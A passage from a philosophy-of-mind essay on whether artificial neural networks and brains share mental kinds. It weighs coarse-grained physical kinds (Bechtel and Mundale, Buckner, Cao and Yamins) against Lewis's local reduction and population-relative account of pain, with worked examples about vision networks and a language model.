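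A difference in material does not justify the identity theorist in limiting the shared kind to behavior. In *The Counter-Revolution over Multiple Realization*, Endicott reads Polger and Shapiro as implying that a brain of neurons and a brain of computer chips would not be a case of multiple realization if both worked by the same mechanistic principles. On that reading, a theorist who follows them already regards the difference between neurons and silicon as irrelevant in itself. A difference in origin does not justify the limit either, since two states can arise in different ways and still do the same thing.

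She has a better reason, which is that training can weaken a match as evidence. Training pushed Centaur's choices toward people's, so a resemblance was likely whether or not the model came to use human processes. By Bayes' theorem, a match that is about equally probable on either hypothesis hardly changes the odds. The same standard applies to people. A teacher who discovers that a student memorized the answer key learns little from the student's perfect score. But an identity theorist who adopts this standard has to give more weight to matches that nobody trained for. Neither Centaur nor the networks of Yamins and colleagues were trained on neural data, so she can't discount their matches with neural activity for this reason.

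Babic and Wilson (2026), in *The Problem of Other AI Minds*, offer a different justification for treating people and machines unequally. They argue that the main strategies for showing that other people are conscious, even if they succeed for humans and some animals, are unlikely to establish whether an AI system is conscious. This could justify more confidence about people than about machines without a double standard. However, their argument concerns consciousness and leads to uncertainty about machines, whereas the behavior-only view denies that a psychological state is shared. To support that denial, a theorist has to find a difference in process for each capacity separately. For example, Centaur's memory for 256 digits is evidence about how it retains digits, but very little evidence about how it parses a sentence.

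## Placing brain and network states in one coarser kind

A theorist who suspects that a person and a network share more than behavior can describe their internal states in less detail, until one description covers both. If that description picks out a physical kind, she can identify the mental state with that kind and count the network's state as an instance of it. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale defended a similar approach for animals in the 1990s. They argued that mental states seem to have many realizers only because philosophers classify mental states more coarsely than brain states.

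### One grain for minds and brains

Putnam asked for a "physical-chemical" state common to every creature in pain. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, replied that neuroscientists do not classify brain states this way. Neuroscientists usually speak of activity in a certain part of the brain, and they ignore many physical differences when deciding which parts count as the same. In the early twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann mapped 47 areas of the human cortex by the types and layering of their cells. He compared 55 species of mammals and gave corresponding areas the same number in each. Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen later distinguished 32 visual areas in the macaque. Cell structure helped them identify only a minority of these areas, while connections helped with nearly all, and the orderly layout of the visual field within an area helped with about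 half. Connections and layout both bear on what an area does, so neuroscientists already classify brain areas partly by function.

On this diagnosis, philosophers overlooked how much detail neuroscientists leave out. The philosophers described hunger so coarsely that a human and an octopus could share it, then described the two brains so finely that they had to differ. This mismatch in grain will always yield one mental state with two realizers. If hunger and the brain are both described coarsely, the two animals share a mental state and a kind of brain activity; if both are described finely, their hungers differ along with their brains, because the animals seek different foods in different ways. The longer journal version, *Multiple realizability revisited* (1999), adds that philosophers had neglected the purposes for which scientists classify. Predicting that an animal will look for food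 takes less detail than predicting which food it will look for.

Bechtel and Mundale limited their claim to organic life, and their evidence came mostly from related mammals. *Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to them, objects that even among animals, two species may have similar brain areas simply because they inherited them from a common ancestor, whether or not the function required that design. The relevant evidence comes from traits that arose separately. Artificial networks share no ancestor with us, so they seem well suited to this test, but they are not fully independent, because engineers borrowed some features of vision networks from research on the visual cortex of cats.

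### Why matching the grain is not enough

Weiskopf points out that a theorist can describe both capacities and mechanisms coarsely and still find multiple realization, if several coarse kinds of mechanism produce one coarse capacity. He calls two classifications aligned when each higher-level category corresponds to exactly one lower-level category, and equal grain does not guarantee alignment. There is also no common scale for comparing the detail in a description of hunger with the detail in a description of a brain area, so it is unclear when their grains are equal.

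A theorist can abuse the choice of grain by coarsening her description of the brain each time a counterexample appears, so that none ever counts against her theory. A critic in the Brains blog discussion *What is “the grain problem”?* complains that Bechtel and Mundale seem to use grain to guarantee a unique realization for every psychological property.

Weiskopf also defends unaligned classifications as a tool of research. A biologist who knows what a type of cell does may list several mechanisms that could do it, then eliminate them by experiment. She needs one broad category for the function and several narrow ones for the candidates. An identity theorist can accept this, since the list reflects what the biologist does not yet know, and perhaps only one of the mechanisms exists. But the theorist still needs a reason, independent of the identity theory, to think that brain and network belong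 together, such as a shared mechanism.

### Transformational abstraction

Cameron Buckner proposed such a mechanism for vision in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), which discusses deep convolutional networks. These networks must handle nuisance variation, meaning differences in position, size, pose or lighting that do not affect what an object is. They alternate two operations. Filter units detect the same small feature, such as a vertical edge, at every place in the image. Pooling units then summarize the responses of neighboring filter units, often by keeping only the largest.

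Suppose four neighboring filter units respond to an edge with 0, 0.9, 0 and 0. The pooling unit passes on 0.9. If the edge moves one place to the right, the responses become 0, 0, 0.9 and 0, but the pooling unit still passes on 0.9. The next layer detects combinations of these pooled features and pools again. After many layers, photographs of chairs from different angles produce patterns of activity that a simple rule can separate from those for tables.

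Buckner calls this process transformational abstraction. He defines one format as more abstract than another, for a given range of tasks, if it tolerates more of the nuisance variation in those tasks. The common kind on his account is therefore a mechanism that repeatedly detects local features and pools them, so that each stage tolerates more variation than the last. A chip running a convolutional network and a mammal's visual cortex would both contain this mechanism.

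In 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described two types of cell in the visual cortex. Simple cells respond to an edge in one place, and complex cells respond to it across a range of places. Hubel and Wiesel supposed that the two types were wired differently, and engineers modeled the filter and pooling units of artificial networks on that wiring. Later work confirmed the two classes of response but found that the wiring varies continuously and that the division arises from how each cell's firing threshold acts on its input. A theorist who defined the kind by the wiring Hubel and Wiesel supposed would therefore include the networks and exclude the cortex.

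The second problem is that engineers can add a little noise to a picture, hardly visible to a person, and make a network confidently mislabel it. Networks with different designs often mislabel the same adversarial images. Buckner responds by restricting what the mechanism explains to which categories are hard to learn, which typical examples look alike, and what information an experimenter can read from each stage. He excludes unnatural images and judgments at the finest resolution. He compares this with a theory of grammar, which need not predict the mistakes of a speaker who is short of oxygen. The comparison is only partly apt, because lack of oxygen interferes with a speaker's mechanism from outside, whereas a network processes an adversarial image in its usual way. The resulting mistake may therefore reveal how the network normally processes images.

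### Mechanistic abstraction

In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) approach the common kind through a standard for good models. David Kaplan and Carl Craver had proposed in 2011 that the parts of a model must correspond to parts of the mechanism. That standard is hard to apply to a network, whose units do not match individual neurons, so Cao and Yamins developed a version called 3M++. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) summarizes the two requirements of 3M++. First, the model must take the same type of input as its target, perform the relevant task and predict the target's behavior. Second, it must correspond to the target through the same kind of transformation that relates one member of the target's species to another.

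The second requirement is the more original. No neuron in one monkey has an exact counterpart in another, but an experimenter can often predict a neuron in monkey B from a weighted sum of neurons in monkey A:

response of B ≈ W × (responses of A)

Here W is a table of weights that the experimenter fits to the data. If a network, using the same sort of table, predicts monkey B about as well as monkey A does, it differs from B only as another monkey might. The common kind then consists of all systems that perform the task and are related to one another by such transformations. Cao and Yamins cite a convolutional network model of the primate visual pathway as satisfying 3M++. A theorist who uses this standard to sort systems into kinds should still report how closely the network meets it, since the best network of 2014 left about half of the explainable variance unexplained.

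This proposal offers a principled way to choose how coarse a description should be, and Cao and Yamins themselves want to use 3M++ to find the right level of abstraction. A description that separates two healthy monkeys is too fine. The permitted transformations must also be simple, or the description becomes too coarse. If any transformation were allowed, the raw image would match a neuron as well as any network could, because the part of the neuron's response that depends on the image is by definition a function of the image.

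Weighted sums cannot show whether two systems work alike under intervention. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) sets out a condition for this. A coarser causal model may ignore distinctions in a finer one as long as interventions still have consistent effects. Suppose two units have activations a and b, and a theorist describes only their sum. If the output depends on a + b, the description is consistent, because setting the units to 1 and 2 has the same effect as setting them to 2 and 1. If the output is a + 2b, the description leaves out a difference that matters, because these settings give 5 and 4 even though the sum is 3 both times.

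A brain and a network could each have the same consistent coarse model, and an identity theorist could propose the physical states it describes as the common kind. But consistency rules out only some bad descriptions. For example, a model containing only the image and the label may be consistent for both systems, even though it describes only their behavior.

### McGrath and Russin's objection

McGrath and Russin argue that an identity theorist who broadens her kinds enough to include artificial network states saves her theory in name only. They accept that neuroscientists use function to help identify brain areas, and they find Bechtel and Mundale's strategy plausible as long as the only other realizers are animals. But a network has no cortex, so a theorist who says that it contains a prefrontal cortex can only mean that some part of it does what the prefrontal cortex does, such as contributing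 to executive function. Anatomy then has no role in the classification. McGrath and Russin allow this as a convenient way to talk about functional analogues, but they do not think it can support an identity theory.

If one accepts the stretched kind anyway, executive function is identical with activity in the prefrontal cortex and so is no longer multiply realized. But "prefrontal cortex" now refers to whatever plays a certain role, which could be silicon circuits or alien tissue. The multiple realization has moved from the mental state to the "brain state". McGrath and Russin call this victory "pyrrhic", because the identity theorist keeps the identity claim by turning brain states into the functional states that Putnam and Fodor had recommended.

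They also object to Bechtel and Mundale, who inferred from the usefulness of neuroscience to psychology that mental states are not multiply realized. The inference fails because studying one realizer can reveal a function that other realizers share. People can play chess with carved pieces or with coconuts in the sand, so being a pawn does not consist in having a particular shape. Yet someone working out the rules by watching could learn a good deal from a carved set, in which the eight pieces of the front row look alike and turn out to move alike. Likewise, neuroscience can help engineers design networks, and networks can suggest hypotheses about brains, even if no mental state is identical with a brain state.

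### Two senses of "abstract"

Polger and Shapiro's work on computation offers material for a reply to McGrath and Russin, though they did not write it as one. In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, they rely on a distinction between two things that people call abstract, the state of a mathematical object and the state of a physical machine described with most of the detail left out. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealized computer, is a mathematical object with unlimited memory, which no physical machine has. Its states cannot be physical states because it is a mathematical object, and this has nothing to do with multiple realization.

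Leaving detail out of a description of a physical state does not change the state. If water is H2O, it is still H2O when someone calls it "the stuff that fills the oceans", and the vagueness of that phrase is no reason to think that water has many realizers. Physicists likewise ignore a ball's color and composition when they calculate how it rolls down a slope, and they don't conclude from this that rolling is multiply realized.

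Polger and Shapiro think Putnam blurred the distinction. He counted a system as having a functional state if some description mapped its physical states onto his automaton's table. Almost anything can meet this definition, and Putnam noted that even an immaterial soul might. He later gave up the theory, partly because he concluded that every physical system realizes every finite automaton. But if "computation" refers to concrete physical changes, only things with suitable causes and effects can perform it, and we need experiments to find out how many kinds of things can.

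An identity theorist can answer that a coarse description of a brain state still describes a physical state. If the description also fits a network state, both are physical states of one kind, and it does not follow that some further, nonphysical kind has two realizers. Smart said only that sensations are brain processes. He did not say what sort of processes they were, so discovering that they are computational would not refute him.

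### Medium independence

An argument by Piccinini would block this answer. He holds that brains compute, that computation is medium-independent, and that whatever is medium-independent is multiply realizable. The vehicles of a computation are the things it processes, such as trains of nerve impulses. If only the rate of the impulses matters, anything that can vary in the corresponding way, such as a voltage, could be the vehicle instead.

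Polger and Shapiro find two definitions of computation in his work. The 2020 definition requires multiply realizable inputs and outputs, so using it to prove that computation is multiply realizable would be circular. The 2015 definition avoids the circle by requiring only that a computation depend on certain dimensions of its vehicles. But every causal process, including the rolling ball, is sensitive to some properties and not others, so this definition doesn't distinguish computation from other causal processes. And if a computation responds to differences between the parts of a vehicle in space and time, then two vehicles that can carry it must be physically alike in those respects and may belong to one coarse physical kind.

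Piccinini has several replies. He already accepts that a sufficiently vague description makes multiple realizability trivial, and he claims medium independence for the property, not the description. Whether a system would give the same result with voltages in place of impulses is a fact about the system, however anyone describes it. Medium independence also distinguishes computation from digestion, since a stomach given a voltage instead of food digests nothing. He does not need computation to be unlike other causal processes, because he regards computational explanations as a type of mechanistic explanation.

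Piccinini shows that impulses and voltages can carry the same computation. Polger and Shapiro show that this does not yet establish multiple realization, because the difference between impulses and voltages might be irrelevant, as they thought the difference between the layers in mammals' brains and the clusters in birds' brains was. Medium independence therefore doesn't settle the dispute, and both sides still have to compare the actual mechanisms.

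### Whether the reply succeeds

The reply defeats one part of McGrath and Russin's objection. They infer "multiply realizable" from "functionally individuated", and the example of water shows that a broad description alone does not justify that inference. But water is an easy case because every sample has the same molecular structure, which the broad description leaves out. The cortex and the chip share no such structure, so a theorist who leaves cells and transistors out of her descriptions still has to say what physical feature the two have in common.

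Putnam's example of a peg and a board suggests what such a feature could be like. A square peg one inch across will not pass through a round hole one inch across, whether the peg is wood or steel. Putnam took this to show that the material doesn't matter. Polger and Shapiro answer that part of the explanation is geometry, which concerns shapes rather than any particular physical kind, and that the rest depends on the peg being rigid. A putty peg would go through. Rigidity is a coarse physical kind that includes both wood and steel.

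So the identity theorist needs a kind that is more like rigidity than like "whatever does the job". One test is whether the kind excludes anything that performs the same role. Buckner's mechanism does. He notes that a network with a single intermediate layer and enough units could in principle approximate any continuous function, including the one that a deep network computes. Such a network would recognize chairs, but it would fall outside the kind because it wouldn't detect and pool features over many stages. Block's look-up table would also fall outside it. "Prefrontal cortex", in the sense that McGrath and Russin criticize, excludes nothing that contributes to executive function, so their objection stands in that case.

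Even in the better case, the identity theorist still identifies a mental kind with a physical kind, but her theory is no longer specifically about brains, and she has to agree with Putnam that a machine could have the mental state. She differs from him in requiring a particular type of mechanism, while he required only a pattern of causes and effects in the whole system. A functionalist who includes the stages of processing in the definition of the function would count nearly the same states as members of the kind. The two would then disagree largely about whether to call the organization of physical parts a physical kind.

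### How much the brain's function depends on its material

An identity theorist can put brain and network states in one coarser kind only if ignoring the brain's chemistry loses little that matters. Rosa Cao, who developed 3M++ with Yamins, argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that ignoring it would lose a great deal for the brain as a whole. She thinks Putnam's conjecture that other materials could do the same job seemed plausible only while people thought of neurons as simple electrical switches.

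In a thought experiment used by Zenon Pylyshyn and others, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs, and the person keeps talking as before. Cao points out that a neuron's inputs and outputs include chemical signals as well as electrical ones. Nitric oxide, a gas, spreads through tissue to cells that have no direct connection with its source. Astrocytes, cells once regarded as mere support, help regulate the connections between neurons. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them, so even a battery-powered chip would have to handle ATP. A neuron's activity also changes the neuron itself and therefore its future responses. In some cases the working unit may be smaller than the cell, since a single branch can release transmitter on its own.

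The chip would have to do all this at the right speed. A universal computer could in theory simulate the chemistry, but Cao points out that even one interaction between two proteins, lasting less than a millisecond, takes an enormous amount of computation to simulate. A device that met every requirement might have to be made of something much like living cells. She concludes that, in general, function constrains material, and the more functions a part serves, the fewer substitutes it has. This position is still functionalist, because material matters only through what it does. She remarks that a functionalist and an identity theorist might agree on which systems have minds, but for different reasons.

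This argument concerns the whole brain, so it leaves room for networks in the case of narrow capacities, where far fewer functional properties matter. Weiskopf describes an experiment that fits this division. In 2000, Attila Szücs and colleagues removed a small circuit from a lobster's nervous system and replaced one of its neurons with an electronic one. The hybrid circuit could produce the same overall pattern of bursts. The electronic neuron did not need to do everything a lobster neuron does, because the experimenters were interested only in the rhythm.

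A coarse kind that includes networks is therefore most credible for a narrow capacity, such as sorting photographs. A theorist who extends it to all of a person's vision has to show that the chemistry she omits makes no difference there, and Cao gives reasons to expect that it does.

### Weiskopf's functional kinds

Weiskopf would also put brain and network states in one kind, but he denies that this supports the identity theory. The lobster's circuit is a central pattern generator, a circuit that produces a regular rhythm for movements such as walking, swimming or digestion. Such circuits differ in size, wiring and cell type, both between and within species. Astrid Prinz and colleagues simulated a very large number of versions of the lobster's circuit with different connections, and 452,516 met fairly narrow criteria for the right rhythm. Biologists still use this one category to explain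 how lampreys swim and how lobsters digest, and engineers use it to build robots.

For Weiskopf, a category is a kind to the extent that well-confirmed models need it as a component and those models apply to many different systems. He does not require many laws that hold of all its members. He doubts, for instance, that there is much to say about all short-term memory buffers, whether they consist of neurons that keep each other active or of electrical registers that a computer refreshes. Kinds in this sense exist at many levels of detail. At the coarser levels they will usually be multiply realized, while at the finest level there may be only one way to build them.

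He also objects that the identity theorist begs the question if she counts two mechanisms as physically the same just because both satisfy a functional description, and that she overrides the classification neurobiologists already have. This objection is fair against a kind like the stretched "prefrontal cortex". It is weaker when she can point to stages and connections that an experimenter could find without first knowing what they were for.

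His criterion is looser than Klein's, which requires findings about one member of a kind to hold for others. This looseness is a weakness when modelers supply both sides of the comparison. Engineers took the idea of pooling from neuroscience, and neuroscientists now use engineers' networks as models of the cortex. A component could therefore appear in many models because the two groups borrow from each other. To rule this out, a theorist has to check whether the shared component predicts anything that nobody built into the models.

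### A test for choosing the grain

A kind has the right grain when it supports predictions beyond those used to define it. Predictions that merely restate the definition don't count, just as they don't count among the findings that carry over from people to networks. A theorist choosing a grain must also exclude predictions that follow mathematically from the definition, and test the rest on systems that weren't used to choose the grain. She should then add a detail if it makes those predictions more accurate, and remove a detail if they hold equally well without it.

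Polger and Shapiro use an example from the philosopher Marc Lange to show why sharing a mathematical consequence does not place things in one scientific kind. A mother cannot divide 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. The same is true of 23 melons or 23 cars, but this does not make strawberries, melons and cars a scientific kind. Likewise, if a person and a network each label 95 percent of the same images correctly, then as a matter of arithmetic they must both succeed or both fail on at least 90 percent of those images, whatever goes on inside them.

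The rule for adding and removing details keeps the theorist from adjusting the grain to suit her conclusion. For example, she may leave out feedback connections only because they add nothing to the predictions in question, not because most vision networks lack them.

### Object recognition at three grains

| Grain | Description of the kind | Predictions beyond the description |
|---|---|---|
| Too coarse | A physical process that turns images into correct labels | Almost none about errors, damage or internal activity |
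| Intermediate | A series of stages that combine local features and tolerate more nuisance variation at each stage | Which categories are hard, and what later stages contain |
| Too fine | The same series of stages in impulse-firing neurons with particular transmitters | Effects of drugs and oxygen loss, in brains only |

At the coarsest grain, the kind includes people, deep networks, the huge single-layer network and a look-up table of photographs. A researcher who learns that a system belongs to this kind knows that it labels images correctly, because that is how the kind is defined, but she cannot tell what would happen if she disabled a tenth of the system's parts. McGrath and Russin's objection is decisive against this kind, and classifying systems this way differs little from the behavior-only view.

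The intermediate kind is close to Buckner's, and it yields at least one surprising prediction. Buckner reports that in networks trained on visual discrimination, information about position and size is most accessible in the deepest layers. One might expect those layers to discard it, since later stages tolerate changes in position and size. In 2016, Ha Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern in macaques, where an object's position, size and pose were easier to read from the inferior temporal cortex than from an earlier visual area. The definition of the kind does not imply this pattern. The match with neural activity that Yamins and colleagues found in 2014 also counts in the kind's favor, because they had not trained their networks on neural data.

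Other predictions at this grain fail. Adversarial images that fool networks seldom fool people. Buckner cited evidence that networks, like children, prefer to group objects by shape over color, but in 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks trained on a standard set of photographs relied heavily on texture. People who saw the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin mostly answered "cat", while the networks tended to answer "elephant". Networks' errors also overlap less with monkeys' errors than one monkey's errors do with another's. The intermediate kind supports some predictions about the order of processing and the content of each stage, but not about the finer pattern of mistakes.

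The theorist might try to fix this by adding detail to her definition of the kind. If feedback connections explained the mistakes, she should include them, which would exclude networks without feedback, though networks with it might remain. She may also have to remove detail. Many recent vision networks are transformers, which compare patches from all over an image and do not need convolution or pooling. If transformers turn out to predict activity in the cortex as well as convolutional networks do, she should remove those two operations from the definition and keep only the growing tolerance across stages.

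The finest-grained description includes the impulses, transmitters and blood supply of the visual cortex. A neurologist needs these details to predict what a drug or a stroke will do, so they belong in a kind for medical purposes. They may not help predict which photographs of chairs look alike. Requiring them also excludes every artificial network by definition, before anyone has tested what it has in common with a brain. If the theorist keeps adding detail, she will eventually put different monkeys' brain states in different kinds.

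The intermediate grain is the best of the three for explaining how a system sorts photographs, and at that grain some networks and the primate visual cortex plausibly belong to one kind. Bechtel and Mundale's rule also applies to the mental side, so a theorist who describes the physical state coarsely must identify it with an equally coarse mental kind, such as sorting objects by category despite nuisance variation. She cannot identify it with everything that happens when a person sees a chair, because most of that would require details she left out to include the network.

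## Identifying mental states separately for each sort of system

A theorist who finds no physical kind common to brains and networks can still identify a mental state with one physical state in humans and, if networks have the mental state at all, with a different physical state in networks. David Lewis proposed this approach, known as local reduction, in a 1969 review of the book in which Putnam's argument first appeared.

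### Lewis's lottery

Lewis compared Putnam's argument to a puzzle about a lottery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out as three seemingly inconsistent claims: the lottery has a single winning number, 03 is the winning number, and 61 is the winning number. The claims are consistent if 03 won this week, 61 won last week, and the first claim means one winning number per week. Three claims about pain can be reconciled in the same way: pain has only one physical realizer, that realizer is C-fiber firing (the stock philosophical example of a human pain state), and that realizer is something else. These are consistent if the first means one realizer per type of nervous system, the second is about humans, and the third is about mollusks. In his abstract of the review, reprinted in the *Bibliography of the Writings of David Lewis*, Lewis suggests that mental terms may denote different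 brain states in different species, "or even different individuals".

Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, gave the reasoning behind such identities. Everyday psychology assigns each mental state M a typical set of causes and effects, which he called the M-role. The argument then has two premises:

1. Mental state M is the state that typically occupies the M-role.
2. Scientists discover that physical state P occupies the M-role.
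3. So M is P.

If different states occupy the role of mental state M in different kinds of creature, the conclusion becomes "M-in-K = P", where K is a kind whose members have physical state P in that role. This is still an identity between types, because many members of K can be in P at many times. Lewis therefore thought that the philosophers who had retreated to token identity didn't need to. He also accepted that artificial intelligences might soon have states very unlike ours in the same roles.

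A network state must at least roughly fill a mental state's role before anyone can identify the two. Lewis let a mental name refer to a state that fills its role imperfectly, but if no state comes close, the name refers to nothing. The boundary between these cases is vague. Lewis compared borderline names to "dephlogisticated air", an eighteenth-century chemical term that may refer to oxygen or to nothing. The J-space in Claude might be a borderline case, since it supports report and silent reasoning but only partly supports using the same content in many operations.

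### One structure at a time

Kim put local reduction in the form of a law:

If x is of structure S, then x is in M if and only if x is in P.

The bridge laws that Fodor attacked were not restricted to things of one structure, so a single creature in M without P refuted them. Robert Richardson pointed out in 1979 that a reductionist needs only one-way laws of the form "if P, then M", which multiple realization does not threaten. But a one-way law cannot support an identity, because it allows something to be in M without being in P. Kim's law holds in both directions, but only among things of structure S, so a network without a visual cortex does not refute a law about humans.

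The opening condition also means that a law established for humans cannot be used to predict anything about networks. Researchers have to find a second law for them, and perhaps a third for networks of another design. Kim did not regard this as a defect, because he thought local reductions were the rule in science and were enough for any reasonable purpose. He also admitted that the relevant structures would probably be narrower than biological species.

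Berent Enç reached a similar position in 1983. As Polger and Shapiro report, he suggested that psychological predicates, properly understood, are indexed to human psychology. A law about memory would then be a law about human memory, even if a textbook omits the word "human". Enç also argued that psychology and neurophysiology influence each other as they develop, which virtually guarantees that their terms will come to cover the same cases. That argument is much weaker for networks, because psychologists developed most of their terms without studying them.

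### Temperature as a precedent

Enç and other defenders of reduction found a precedent in physics. In a gas at 300 K, about 27 °C, the mean kinetic energy of a molecule's movement from place to place is:

(3/2)kT = 1.5 × (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300 ≈ 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. A vacuum can also have a temperature, although it contains no molecules. If the walls of an empty box are at 300 K, thermal radiation fills the box with an energy density of:

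aT⁴ = (7.57 × 10⁻¹⁶) × 300⁴ ≈ 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ joules per cubic meter

where a is the radiation constant. So one temperature corresponds to an energy per molecule in the gas and to an energy per volume in the radiation. The two quantities also change differently. Heating both systems to 600 K doubles the first and multiplies the second by 16. Philosophers often add solids to the list, but the mean kinetic energy of an atom in a warm solid is usually close to (3/2)kT as well, so radiation is the clearer example.

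Physicists nevertheless have a reason to use one word for both. If the gas and the radiation are at the same temperature and can exchange energy, there is no net flow between them. The general definition explains why:

1/T = dS/dE, with the volume held fixed

E is a system's energy, and S is its entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with that energy. If two systems exchange energy, their total entropy is greatest when dS/dE is the same for both, which means their temperatures are equal.

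Both local formulas follow from this definition. For a gas of N single atoms, S = (3/2)Nk ln E plus a constant. Differentiating gives 1/T = (3/2)Nk/E, so the energy per atom is (3/2)kT. For radiation in a fixed volume, S is proportional to E^(3/4), so 1/T is proportional to E^(−1/4) and E is proportional to T⁴.

The derivation makes temperature a less straightforward precedent than defenders of local reduction suppose. Scientists relate the word "temperature" to different microscopic quantities in different systems, but they also have a definition that covers every case. An opponent can therefore say that temperature is one very coarse physical kind and that the local formulas only describe how it appears in each system.

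Psychologists have nothing as exact as the general definition. The closest they have is a mental state's causal role, which the human and network occupants share and which researchers can use to look for them. However, nobody can calculate from the role and a wiring diagram which state will occupy it, the way a physicist can calculate the energy of a gas. Psychologists also have no counterpart to a thermometer, which can come to equilibrium with either system. A decoder that reads object categories from a monkey's cortex gives meaningless results on a network until someone refits it. If networks followed Shepard's curve for generalization, psychologists would have one law for both humans and networks, but they would still be far from a general definition of a mental state.

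### Mad pain and Martian pain

In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), Lewis explained how a state could be pain for one sort of creature and not for another. He imagined a madman whose pain comes from moderate exercise on an empty stomach and turns his mind to mathematics. He also imagined a Martian whose pain has the usual causes and effects but consists in the inflation of cavities in his feet. A simple functionalist theory excludes the madman's pain because it has the wrong causes and effects, while an identity theory based on human brains excludes the Martian's.

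Lewis's solution was to define pain relative to a population. A state is pain for a population if, with few exceptions, it has the causes and effects of pain in members of that population. An individual is in pain if he is in the state that is pain for the appropriate population. The madman is in pain because he is in the state that plays the role of pain in other people, and the Martian is in pain because the state of his foot cavities plays that role in Martians.

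Lewis gave four criteria for the appropriate population, which Alward (2004), in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, lists as follows:

1. It is the human population.
2. The individual belongs to it.
3. The individual is not exceptional in it.
4. It is a natural kind, such as a species.

Alward counts how many criteria each candidate population meets and finds two ties. For the madman, the human population meets criteria 1, 2 and 4, but a wider natural group in which his state's odd role was normal would meet 2, 3 and 4. Breaking this tie in favor of humans requires giving criterion 1 more weight than criterion 3. For an artificially intelligent robot, the population of robots of its design meets 2 and 3, while the human population meets 1 and 4. Alward argues that breaking this tie in favor of robots requires the opposite weighting, and concludes that Lewis's view may be beyond saving.

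The second requirement holds if criteria 2 and 4 have equal weight, but not if criterion 2 outweighs criterion 4 by enough. Suppose the four criteria have weights of 2, 5, 1 and 3. In the madman's case, humans then score 10 and the wider group scores 9. In the robot's case, robots score 6 and humans score 5. It is also reasonable to give membership the most weight, since it would be odd to decide whether a robot is in pain by looking at a group it does not belong to. These weights do not solve every case. If a mad Martian belonged to a wider natural group in which his state's role was normal, that group would meet every criterion that the Martian species meets, and criterion 3 as well.

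### The population for a network

Alward's robot belongs to a population of similarly designed robots. An artificial network could belong to a population defined by its architecture, its training run, its set of weights or a single running copy, and the choice among these can change which mental state the network is in.

Suppose a company trains a language model in which activity along a certain direction, D, leads to answers about spiders. The company makes many variants of the model by further training, and D keeps this role in nearly all of them. In one variant, D leads to answers about ants instead. One machine running that variant has a memory fault that makes D lead to answers about crabs. A user asks the copy on that machine how many legs an animal has, D becomes active, and the copy answers ten. If the copy has an animal in mind, which animal is it?

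| Population | Typical role of D in that population | What the copy has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture: all networks of this design, however trained | None, because each training run gives D a different role | Nothing that D determines |
| Training run: the original model and all its variants | Leads to answers about spiders | A spider |
| Set of weights: all copies of the one variant | Leads to answers about ants | An ant |
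| Running copy: this machine only | Leads to answers about crabs | A crab |

The machine's activity is the same in every row. The last row is the least useful to an identity theorist because whatever a single copy does is typical of that copy. No network could then be like Lewis's madman, and the view would become the simple functionalism he was trying to improve on.

The first row might be too pessimistic. Lewis warned against finding variation where a better description would remove it. He imagined two calculators of the same design, each with a switch that selects which of two registers holds a carried number. If the switches are set differently, one machine carries in register A and the other in register B. Lewis advised describing both as carrying in the register that the switch selects. Similarly, a theorist could say that networks of the same design use whichever direction the Jacobian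 lens assigns to "spider", even if its coordinates differ between training runs. But an engineer can find a calculator's switch without knowing what carrying is, whereas the lens finds directions by their effects on output, so the theorist would come close to defining the state by its role again.

Lewis's fourth criterion helps somewhat in choosing between the training run and the set of weights. Networks have no species, but a theorist can ask how far findings carry over from one network to another. Findings about one copy should hold for every copy with the same weights, apart from faults and rounding errors. They may also hold for variants from the same training run, but researchers have to check each one. The set of weights is therefore the safest default, and a theorist can widen the population to include variants in which the same intervention on D has the same effect. Under this rule,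 the faulty copy is holding an ant in mind and malfunctioning. Anyone who thinks it is obviously holding a crab in mind is judging it by its own causes and effects, as a simple functionalist would.

### Mental states that depend on other systems

On Lewis's account, an individual's mental state can depend on facts about others. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide*, imagines a madman in a state that is pain for most people but plays the role of hunger for him. If he killed everyone unlike him, he would no longer be exceptional, and his pain would become hunger without any change in his body. Schwitzgebel thinks that materialists must accept this result, deny mad pain or deny Martian pain, and that all three options are bizarre. *Of mice and madmen* traces a related problem to Lewis's use of what is statistically normal in a population to determine its members' states,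 but does not treat this as a reason to reject his approach.

With networks, deleting some files would be enough to produce the same result. If the population is the training run, a company that erased every other variant would change what the remaining one had in mind from a spider to an ant. The stakes would be higher for pain. Lewis (1983) insisted in *Philosophical Papers* that "pain is a feeling", so a theory of which states are pain is also a theory of which states hurt. Deleting files in one building could then determine whether a machine in another was suffering.

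A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post replied that the appropriate population can include members that no longer exist. If a car maker designs a model with seatbelts, builds one prototype without them and goes bankrupt, the prototype is still an unusual example of its model. Schwitzgebel answered that whether someone is in pain now would then depend on remote history, even if that history had left no trace in them.

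The reply is more convincing for what a state represents than for whether it hurts. Whether a mark means "spider" can plausibly depend on how others use it or where it came from, but a pain seems to depend only on what is happening in the creature that feels it. Choosing the set of weights also makes the problem less serious, because the stored weights remain the standard for each copy however many are running. Deleting the other copies would therefore not make a faulty one normal.

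### How local reduction differs from kind splitting

A theorist who splits the kind says that "holding a spider in mind" either names one kind of state in people and another in networks, or is only a loose label for both. A theorist who reduces locally can say that the phrase means the same thing in both cases because it refers to whatever physical state plays a certain role. It refers to different physical states in people and networks, just as "the winning number" refers to different numbers from week to week without changing its meaning.

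In the lottery comparison, "the winning number" usually refers to the number for the week the speakers have in mind. The comparison needs refining for a claim such as "everyone in the clinic is in pain" when some patients are human and others are Martian, because no single population chosen by the speaker would make it true. Schwarz, in *Lewisian Semantics for Restricted Type-Identities II*, therefore lets the relevant population depend on the individual under discussion as well as on the speaker's context. Ordinary language already works this way in "the winning number appears in the paper every week", which does not require the same number to win each time.

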